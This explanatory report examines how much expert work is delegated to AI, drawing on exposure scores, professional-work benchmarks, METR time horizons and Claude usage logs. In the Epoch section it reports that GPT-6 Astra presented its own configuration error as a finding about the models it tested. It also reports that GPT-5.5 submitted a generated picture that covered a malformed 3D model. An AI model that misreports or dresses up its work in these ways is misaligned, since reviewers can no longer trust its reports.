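# How much expert work is delegated to AI: the evidence from software engineering and other professions

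## What it means to delegate a task to AI, and how it is counted

Delegating expert work to AI means giving an AI model a whole task that a trained professional would otherwise do, while a person sets the goal and judges the result. These models are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code. Software engineers have gone furthest in delegating work to AI, but lawyers, financial analysts, scientists and customer support staff also hand over parts of their work.

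It is hard to tell from published figures how much work experts delegate to AI, because the figures count different things. A company may report the share of its code that AI writes, while a survey reports the share of workers who use AI and a research group estimates the share of tasks that AI could speed up. Comparing these percentages requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

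Economists who study technology and work usually start from the task, a single unit of work such as drafting a contract clause, and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a count of "teachers affected by AI" doesn't show which parts of their work AI can do. The split also affects pay. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), tasks that a technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value.

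Nearly all of this research relies on one public database, O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database contains more than 900 occupation profiles and over 19,000 task statements, linked to about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations. The Department of Labor says the information comes from continuing surveys of workers, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

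O\*NET OnLine, for example, lists 17 tasks for software developers, and only about three of them plainly involve programming: modifying existing software, designing and developing systems, and developing or directing testing, programming and documentation. The others include analyzing what users need, consulting customers about project status, writing reports, coordinating installations, supervising other programmers and training users. Even if an AI wrote all of a developer's code, many of the listed tasks would still not be delegated to it.

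The list does not show how many hours each task takes, so researchers have to estimate this before they can draw conclusions about a whole job. Some give double weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core. Others derive time shares from O\*NET's survey answers on how often workers do each task, and Anthropic has used its own model, Claude, to estimate them.

### Chat, coding assistance and agents

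Suppose a company's billing program charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and an engineer has to fix it. In a chat, the engineer pastes in the suspect code, asks what is wrong, copies the correction back and tests it. With coding assistance, the model proposes the next few lines in the editor as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or rejects each proposal. In agentic work, the engineer describes the fault and asks the model to fix it. The model then searches the files, reproduces the error, edits the code, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and submits a change for the engineer to review.

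A person hands over the whole task only in the agentic version. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as files, code and a web browser, to reach a goal. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the working loop. A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an AI, from the first instruction to the last output. Firms can also build a model into their own software through an API, a programming interface, instead of using a chat window. For example, a support system can send every incoming complaint to a model for sorting without anyone typing.

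The software through which people use an AI model affects how much they delegate, even when they want the same product. Anthropic compared sessions in its chat products with sessions in Claude Code, its agentic tool. A typical chat session that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same tasks. Claude Code users also choose stronger models more often, but this does not fully explain the gap, because a difference of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used one model family, Sonnet.

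Researchers who study usage logs divide sessions broadly into automation, where the AI does the task with little input from the person, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. Anthropic counts a session as automated if the user gives an instruction ("translate this document") or sends the output back for changes, such as making an email more casual. Automation in this sense is broader than delegation, since it includes translating one sentence on request, which few people would call handing over expert work. Counting a session as automated also doesn't mean that anyone lost a job.

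### Theoretical, observed and reported exposure

"Exposure" is the usual term for how far AI reaches into an occupation's tasks. It comes in three versions.

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do or speed up. The standard measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Its title plays on two meanings of the abbreviation: the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for inventions like the steam engine that spread through the whole economy. Human annotators and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted work tasks into classes:

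- E0, no exposure: the model would not cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a model in a plain chat window would cut the time by at least half.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not reach that mark, but software that someone could build around it would. (The study folds tasks that need image abilities into this class.)

"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. From the labels the study computes three scores for each occupation. The lowest, alpha, is the share of tasks in E1. The highest, zeta, is the share in E1 and E2 together. The one that most later research uses lies between them:

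beta = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0, has an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6.

Using beta, the study estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on software that people have yet to build. By the human annotators' ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a model alone, but as many as 49% did when added software was counted in full. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives a similar range, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

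Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast job losses, though people often cite their numbers that way, and they did not predict whether or when firms would adopt the technology. Their measure does not separate tools that help a worker from tools that replace one, and a high score does not mean that a model could do the task unaided. They also doubted parts of their method. The annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and humans and GPT-4 chose the same class only about two thirds of the time. A more basic worry was that a job may not break down fully into tasks, since some of what makes a person competent never appears on a list. If so, they wrote, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

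The scores are also out of date. The 2023 instructions told annotators to imagine a model far more limited than the agents of 2026, one that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer models rate the tasks again, considering current systems and consulting passages from news and research. After the researchers adjusted the ratings to fit observed Claude usage, scores moved in both directions, rising from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and falling from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters.

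Their more troubling result is how much the count of exposed workers depends on the 0.5 in the formula, which is the weight given to tasks that need added software. With the 2023 labels, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above one half is 5.5 million if these tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million at the customary weight of 0.5, and 74.1 million if they count in full. No data can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much credit to give software that does not exist yet. Any headline about "exposed workers" depends on this choice, which is usually unstated.

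Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that usage logs show people doing with AI. In Anthropic's version, a task scores zero unless it has enough work-related use of Claude and a 2023 beta of at least 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues give the threshold for use as 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic. Tasks that pass receive full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentative. Anthropic then averages the scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. If one task takes 20% of the week and shows only automated use, another takes 20% and shows only augmentative use, and the rest never appear in the logs, the job's observed exposure is 20% plus 10%, or 30%.

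A task counts as covered once it appears often enough in the logs, even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, so 30% coverage does not mean that AI does 30% of the job. The measure can also understate AI use, because it leaves out whatever people do with other companies' models and gives a zero to any task that the 2023 scores rated as unexposed, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude usage in the logs behind the measure, so this filter discards little. But it makes the theoretical and observed scores agree more than they otherwise would, so one cannot confirm the other. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, rejects the hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption for this reason.

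The gap between theoretical and observed exposure is wide even where AI use is heaviest. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Some of the gap reflects what models cannot do. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result account for more of it. For example, authorizing drug refills counts as fully exposed in the 2023 scores, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

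Reported exposure is the share of their own tasks that workers say AI could do entirely on its own today. Anthropic asked Claude users for this share in a survey launched in April 2026, with five answer bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Across occupations, the answers generally fell above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure. Unlike most of the 2023 annotators, these workers know the jobs they are rating. But they all use Claude, the analysis left out infrequent users, and about 30% of the roughly 9,700 people in it worked in computer and mathematical occupations, so their answers don't represent the workforce as a whole.

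### What each kind of evidence counts

Besides using exposure scores, researchers test models directly, search code for signs of AI, run experiments and examine company records. Each method divides one quantity by another, and many apparent contradictions in this field disappear when both quantities are stated.

| Evidence | Numerator | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tasks that a model completes to a set standard | All tasks in the test | Test designers favor tasks with clear instructions and checkable results |
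| Usage logs | Sessions that a classifier assigns to a task | All sessions on one company's platform | Non-users and rival products are missing, and the classifier has to guess the user's job |
| Traces in code | Commits, pull requests or lines that carry a sign of AI authorship | All commits, pull requests or lines in the code searched | AI code without a marker escapes the count, and public code may differ from private code |
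| Surveys | Workers or firms that say they use AI | All who answer, or all who do the task | People misremember, and keen users may be likelier to answer |
| Experiments | Change in time, output or quality among people with AI | The same result among people without it | The tasks are few, and the tools may be out of date by publication |
| Firm and payroll records | AI output, agent hours or jobs | Total output, employee hours or earlier employment | Firms that publish are unusual, and hiring changes for many other reasons |

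(A commit is a saved change to a code base; a pull request is a proposal to merge such changes into the shared version.)

Usage logs are the most detailed of these sources and the easiest to misread. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, which makes it possible to classify far more conversations than a human team could. Matching those conversations to O\*NET tasks is less reliable, because the same activity serves different purposes in different jobs and the classifier usually has no information about the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written materials or documents, a task that O\*NET assigns to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. The category probably included lawyers editing briefs and scientists editing papers. The same researchers compared task-level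 figures from Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and their own survey, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources.

Unlike the logs, their survey can measure what share of the people who do a task use AI for it, because it includes workers who never use AI. Each worker sees the ten most important activities for their occupation and reports which ones they do, then which of those they regularly use generative AI for. The results can also be used to check scores of theoretical exposure to AI, which account for between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. The survey still counts help of any kind, so a worker who asks for a synonym and a worker who delegates a whole report can give the same answer.

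Company records come closest to measuring the work itself, but their units need careful interpretation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio doesn't show what share of the work agents did, because one person can run several agents at once and an hour of agent time has no fixed equivalent in human time. Anthropic is also very unlike a typical employer.

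### Ninety percent of the code, one percent of the work

The share of work delegated to AI can vary widely with the choice of denominator. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and, without AI, would spend 12 of them writing code. An agent now writes 90% of the lines, about the share Anthropic reports for its own code. If coding time is proportional to lines written, the agent has taken on 10.8 hours of work, or 27% of the week.

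Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). If everyone in those occupations delegated as much as this engineer, and nobody elsewhere delegated anything, agents would be doing about 1% of all working time (27% of 3.4%).

| Share of what? | Agent's share |
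|---|---|
| The engineer's lines of code | 90% |
| The engineer's working week | 27% |
| All working time in the economy | About 1% |

The claims "AI writes 90% of our code" and "AI does a small part of the economy's work" can both be true, even of the same engineer in the same week.

The weakest assumption is that an agent's share of the lines of code equals its share of the coding hours. If the agent's 90% is mostly routine code that would have taken the engineer only half of the 12 hours, its share of the week drops to 15% and its share of all working time to 0.6%. The engineer also saves less than 10.8 hours, since part of that time now goes to writing instructions and checking results. The estimate could also be too low, because agents can draft the reports and analyze the requirements as well. If they took on half of the other 28 hours, their share of the week would reach 62%, but their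 share of all working time would still be about 2.5%. That share could not pass 4% even if agents did everything in every computer job, so any larger share has to come from other occupations.

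## What frontier models can complete in tests built from professional work

Professionals can only delegate tasks that a model can do. Researchers measure that ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Several recent benchmarks consist of professional work instead of exam questions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them in February 2026 and found top scores of 74%, 30% and 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved both the 30% and the 4% scores.

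### Tasks that experts write for a test

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a wide range of the economy, choosing 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task is a written request, often with reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a potential client. The model receives a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces a spreadsheet. Experts took about seven hours per task on average.

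Experts grade each task by comparing the model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choosing the better one or calling a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Counting ties can make a large difference, since the standard GPT-5.2 at a high effort setting scored 71% but won only 50% outright.

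A win in GDPval means that an expert preferred the model's document, but the document may still contain mistakes. Nor does a win show that the model could have worked out what to write without the request, because the request and its files contain everything the model needs apart from what it can find on the web. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks have become easier with time. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write in hindsight.

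In APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, the model has to search for the information it needs. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. The model works in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. For example, it may have to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law, while the folders also contain material on an unrelated client and on non-EU privacy laws. About 90% of the tasks require a text answer, and another AI model checks the facts in it against a rubric, which lists what a correct answer must contain.

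The 30% that Opus 4.6 scored on this test in February 2026 is hard to compare with GDPval's 74%. Mercor's reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the low score partly reflects how they chose the tasks. It is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary office work. The scaffold may also have lowered the models' scores. It offered 79 tools, many of them thin wrappers around common programming libraries that models already know how to use, and Brand and Burnham suspected that a coding agent such as Claude Code would have done better.

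Both tests depend on someone's view of which work is worth including. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy, as OpenAI did, because many tasks are not valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score in November 2026, although it did badly on the software engineering tasks. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but it makes GDPx a poor measure of how much of the economy's expert work AI could take on.

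### Freelance projects that someone has already sold

The Remote Labor Index is built mostly from finished commercial work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies data for AI training (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

The researchers began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped those that require physical labor, those whose results take a long time to appear (such as improving a site's rank in search engines), and those whose output a reviewer cannot easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They posted a job in each of the remaining 43 categories, asking freelancers to sell samples of their past work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and supplied 550 projects at an average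 price of $41. After several rounds of review, the index held 240 projects in 23 categories, including a few dozen projects from other sources.

Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the work that the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, while a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. One project was a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features, and another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

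An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone to produce a submission. Three people then compare it with the professional's and judge whether it satisfies the brief as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

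The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to drop as AI work improves and the decisions become closer.

In October 2025, the six AI agents tested failed almost every project. The best, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of 240, an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 managed 1.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper work.

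Many of the failures were basic errors rather than lapses in fine professional judgment. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to the next (a submission could have several of these faults). Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drew a house whose appearance changed between views. They did better at creating sound effects and logos, separating vocals from accompaniment, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

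The Remote Labor Index covers less than its name suggests. It has no projects that involve a team or conversations with a client, and it excludes back-end programming, a field where models are strong. The low scores therefore don't show that AI is useless for the remote work it leaves out, and even a high score would not show that AI could do remote work in general.

### The rise to 15.8%

By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest automation rate, completing 15.8% of projects (38 of 240), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Opus 4.6 held the previous record of 4.2%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any model in this round.

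The evaluators also gave the new models far better working conditions. In the first round an agent had one hour for a project, on a computer with little relevant software. In the mid-2026 round the setup was as follows:

- Each model ran in its own company's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.
- It worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for 3D modeling, design, video, audio and documents.
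- It had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one.
- A second agent, the critic, opened the files and reviewed them as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.

Better models probably account for a good part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the setup changed too. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the evaluators had already extended the time limit and installed more software before testing it. In the mid-2026 round, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same coding agent, although it had a larger budget. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, because agents without one overrate their own work, but how much it contributed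 is less clear.

The budget cap of $150 was three quarters of the $200 that a client paid for the median project, and about five in six projects still failed. A client who delegated such projects to agents would need to check each result and pay a person to redo most of them. Agents could still save money on larger projects, for which people charge thousands of dollars.

The failures of the newer models look different from those of 2025. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The center published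 three of Fable 5's submissions as examples and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

### An automated judge that was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the center built a judge from a frontier model to replace it. The judge opened both submissions in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its results for four earlier models matched the human graders' combined figure of 3.3%, then tested the judge on work from two models it had not graded before.

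| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3, which made it seem that these models could complete nearly a fifth of the projects. Its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90), so it could help to track which models are ahead, but not how many projects they can complete.

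The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To notice that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes inside, and agents are still poor at using that kind of software. Newer models also produce work that looks better at first glance, which would explain why a threshold that suited older models no longer worked.

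This does not discredit every automated score. The rubrics in APEX-Agents list facts, and checking whether an answer contains a given number is much easier than judging an animation. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for them.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

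Freelance work suits a self-contained test because an outsider can do it from a brief. Employees rely on more context, such as how their organization likes things done, where it keeps its files and what it has tried before. Epoch AI has tried to include some of this context by testing models on the work of its own staff.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes choosing tasks that people do regularly at work, testing how well AI agents do them, and repeating the test as the agents improve. The testing began with one researcher, Anson Ho, and in February 2026 the agents failed all of his tasks.

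Epoch later expanded the idea into its Automation Reports. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

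Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on what it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. If a person had submitted the outputs behind the 65% average, Epoch would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision.

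The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart that was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. The open-weight models in the test, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

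GPT-6 Astra's mistake would cause problems in delegated work, because the report of the experiment could look complete. A reviewer has to ask why so many runs came back empty to find the error, and that requires knowing how such an experiment should go. Hong and colleagues note that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in outputs like this one.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so even models that led on benchmarks in general could not do this work unaided.

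Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and the people who set the standard were judging their own profession. The average also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the score could stay well below 100% while the staff delegate more of their work.

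### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Information the model gets | What counts as success | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | All that the task needs, or can be found on the web | An expert prefers the output to a professional's, or calls a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | What the task needs, among many irrelevant files | The facts in the answer match a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
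| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is as good as the professional's | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| Epoch's Automation Reports | About what a new employee gets | Each item on the rubric counts separately | 65% (October 2026) |

The two highest figures come from the two more lenient scoring methods. In GDPval, a model gets full credit when an expert likes its document at least as much as the human one, even if both need another round of editing. In Epoch's test, a model gets credit for the parts it did well. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a nearly finished product.

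When a rubric gives partial credit, a model can score 65% and still produce almost no work that would be accepted. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 65%, but it meets all ten in only about 1.3% of attempts (0.65 to the tenth power). To deliver a flawless product half the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. A further gain of six points, to 99%, would raise the share of flawless products to about 90%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the share of flawless products would be higher than these calculations suggest.

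Performance also depends on the medium of the work. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text, spreadsheets and other office files, while the Remote Labor Index focuses more on design, video, audio and 3D models, because its reviewers had to be able to see or hear the result. Models are weaker at this kind of work and also worse at checking it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not verify what they had made, particularly in architecture, game development and web development. The agents also lack some standard tools, because Photoshop and some other leading design programs do not run on their Linux desktops.

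The effect of context is harder to judge because no two of these tests differ only in context. Opus 4.6 scored much lower on APEX-Agents, where the folders are cluttered, than the leading models did on GDPval, but the APEX-Agents tasks were also deliberately hard. Epoch's staff saw the clearest effects of missing context, such as the chart that ignored the house style, but there the model had plenty of examples and failed to draw the right conclusions from them.

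In all four tests, the model gets its instructions once and submits its work once. It cannot ask the client questions or get comments on a draft. This makes the tests harder than ordinary delegation, in which a person can fix a poor first attempt. But the tests are also easier in one way, because someone has already decided what the task is and written it down. Brand and Burnham therefore expected that even models with very high scores would change how professionals work without replacing them, with people spending less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

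### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses ability as a length of time. It collects tasks, most of them in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours of human work, and times skilled people doing them. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, so METR can fit a curve of this form to each model's results:

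chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1 would complete 80% of the tasks that take a person one hour, and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only one hour, which is the more useful number for someone who wants to delegate work without redoing much of it.

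When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. Newer models have much longer horizons, and forecasters often extrapolate from the trend.

The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index, using the times professionals reported for each project. It did not work because the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, which corresponds to a b of zero or below in METR's formula. When b is zero, the chance of success is the same for every length of task, so there is no horizon to report.

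This is compatible with METR's result on software. Software tasks resemble one another, and a longer one usually has more steps at which something can go wrong, so its length is a fair guide to its difficulty. The freelance projects vary much more, so the type of work affects the outcome more than the number of hours does. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a game in real time can be quick for a skilled person but is still beyond current models, while a digital illustration that takes a person hours may take a model minutes.

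The flat line is based on limited data. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across all project lengths, and the freelancers reported their own times, although these fit well with what they were paid. Success could also decline with length within every category of work but look flat overall, if longer projects fell more often into categories that suit AI.

Given these two results, a software engineer deciding what to delegate can use a task's expected length as a rough guide to whether an agent will complete it. A client with a design, video or music project needs to know how well agents handle that particular kind of work, because the project's length does not predict whether they will succeed.

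## Which tasks people hand to AI, according to usage logs

Usage logs from AI companies record the tasks people bring to a model, unlike benchmarks, which test models on tasks researchers have chosen. The main source is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude with data going back to January 2025. OpenAI has published similar figures for ChatGPT, and Microsoft for Copilot.

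### How a private conversation becomes a statistic

For the January 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic drew a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and one million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then answered a fixed set of questions about each one: which O\*NET task it matched, whether it was for work, coursework or personal use, how much the user left the model to decide, how long a person would have needed without AI, and whether the task succeeded. Anthropic published only totals and left out small groups, such as a task in one country with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

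A one-week sample can mislead because people use AI differently depending on the day and time of year. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of Claude use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic therefore began sampling every day for the June 2026 edition.

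Chats and API use are also counted differently. A chat counts once regardless of length, while an API record is a single prompt and its response, even when they are part of a longer session. An agent that calls the model 40 times to fix one bug can therefore add 40 records to the API sample, possibly under several tasks.

The company checked the classifiers by comparing their answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had shared as feedback. It checked only for "directional accuracy", meaning that a task rated as harder or longer than another tends to be so. The success ratings need particular caution because Claude rates its own work from the transcript, which doesn't show whether a report later turned out to contain a mistake.

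Matching conversations to occupations adds another error, since people use AI for work outside their own field. A count of marketing tasks, for example, includes tasks from many people who don't work in marketing. In the OpenAI study *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, the sample held more than 800,000 messages from US users, and a model assigned each message one O\*NET activity, using up to nine earlier messages as context.

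The final percentages depend on choices that are easy to miss. In the January 2026 edition, computer and mathematical tasks make up 46% of the November API sample in one chapter and 52% in another. The office and administrative share rises by a similar proportion, from 13% to 15%, so the second chapter probably excludes records that matched no occupation.

### What people brought to Claude

Coding is the largest use of Claude by a wide margin. In November 2025, the most common single task was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025, and were at 34% in November 2025 and 35% in February 2026.

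| Sample | Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | Ten most common tasks, API | Automated, Claude.ai | Augmented, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | – | Slightly above 52% |

The top ten tasks' share of Claude.ai usage fell from 24% to 19% in three months, but this is weak evidence that people were delegating a wider range of work, because Anthropic attributes much of the fall to other changes. Coding was moving to Claude Code, whose traffic is counted under the API. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Work made up the remaining 46% or so in both samples, and nearly all the work tasks in the February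 sample had also appeared in earlier ones.

The newcomers also brought lower-wage tasks. If each task is valued at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it, the average on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Questions about sports results and the weather lowered the average, as did the movement of coding off the site.

API traffic gives a better view of routine business work, because firms use the API to build Claude into their own systems. In November 2025, three quarters of API records were automated, compared with less than half of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative tasks had grown by three percentage points since August, to 13%. One cluster, personalized sales emails to other businesses, made up 0.47% of API traffic. By February 2026, the share of traffic had at least doubled for both sales outreach (such as researching potential customers) and market trading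 (such as monitoring positions and proposing investments).

The June 2026 edition was still the latest in mid-November, when Anthropic's index page listed its last update as June 26. The company has since published *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a separate study of 207,000 research sessions.

### What work conversations produce, and what they cost

The June edition added a classifier that identifies the main output of each conversation in chat and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer agentic tasks. A fifth of work conversations produced a document or report, followed by explanations at 9%, email drafts at 7%, and summaries or analyses at 6%. Outputs are a better guide to delegation than topics because they show whether a person received finished work, such as a report, or an explanation to use in doing the work themselves.

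Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of outputs across all chat and Cowork conversations, work-related or not. Computer and mathematical tasks had about twice that share on Claude.ai in February. The two samples cover different months and products, but part of the gap may come from people who discuss code and get an explanation instead of a program.

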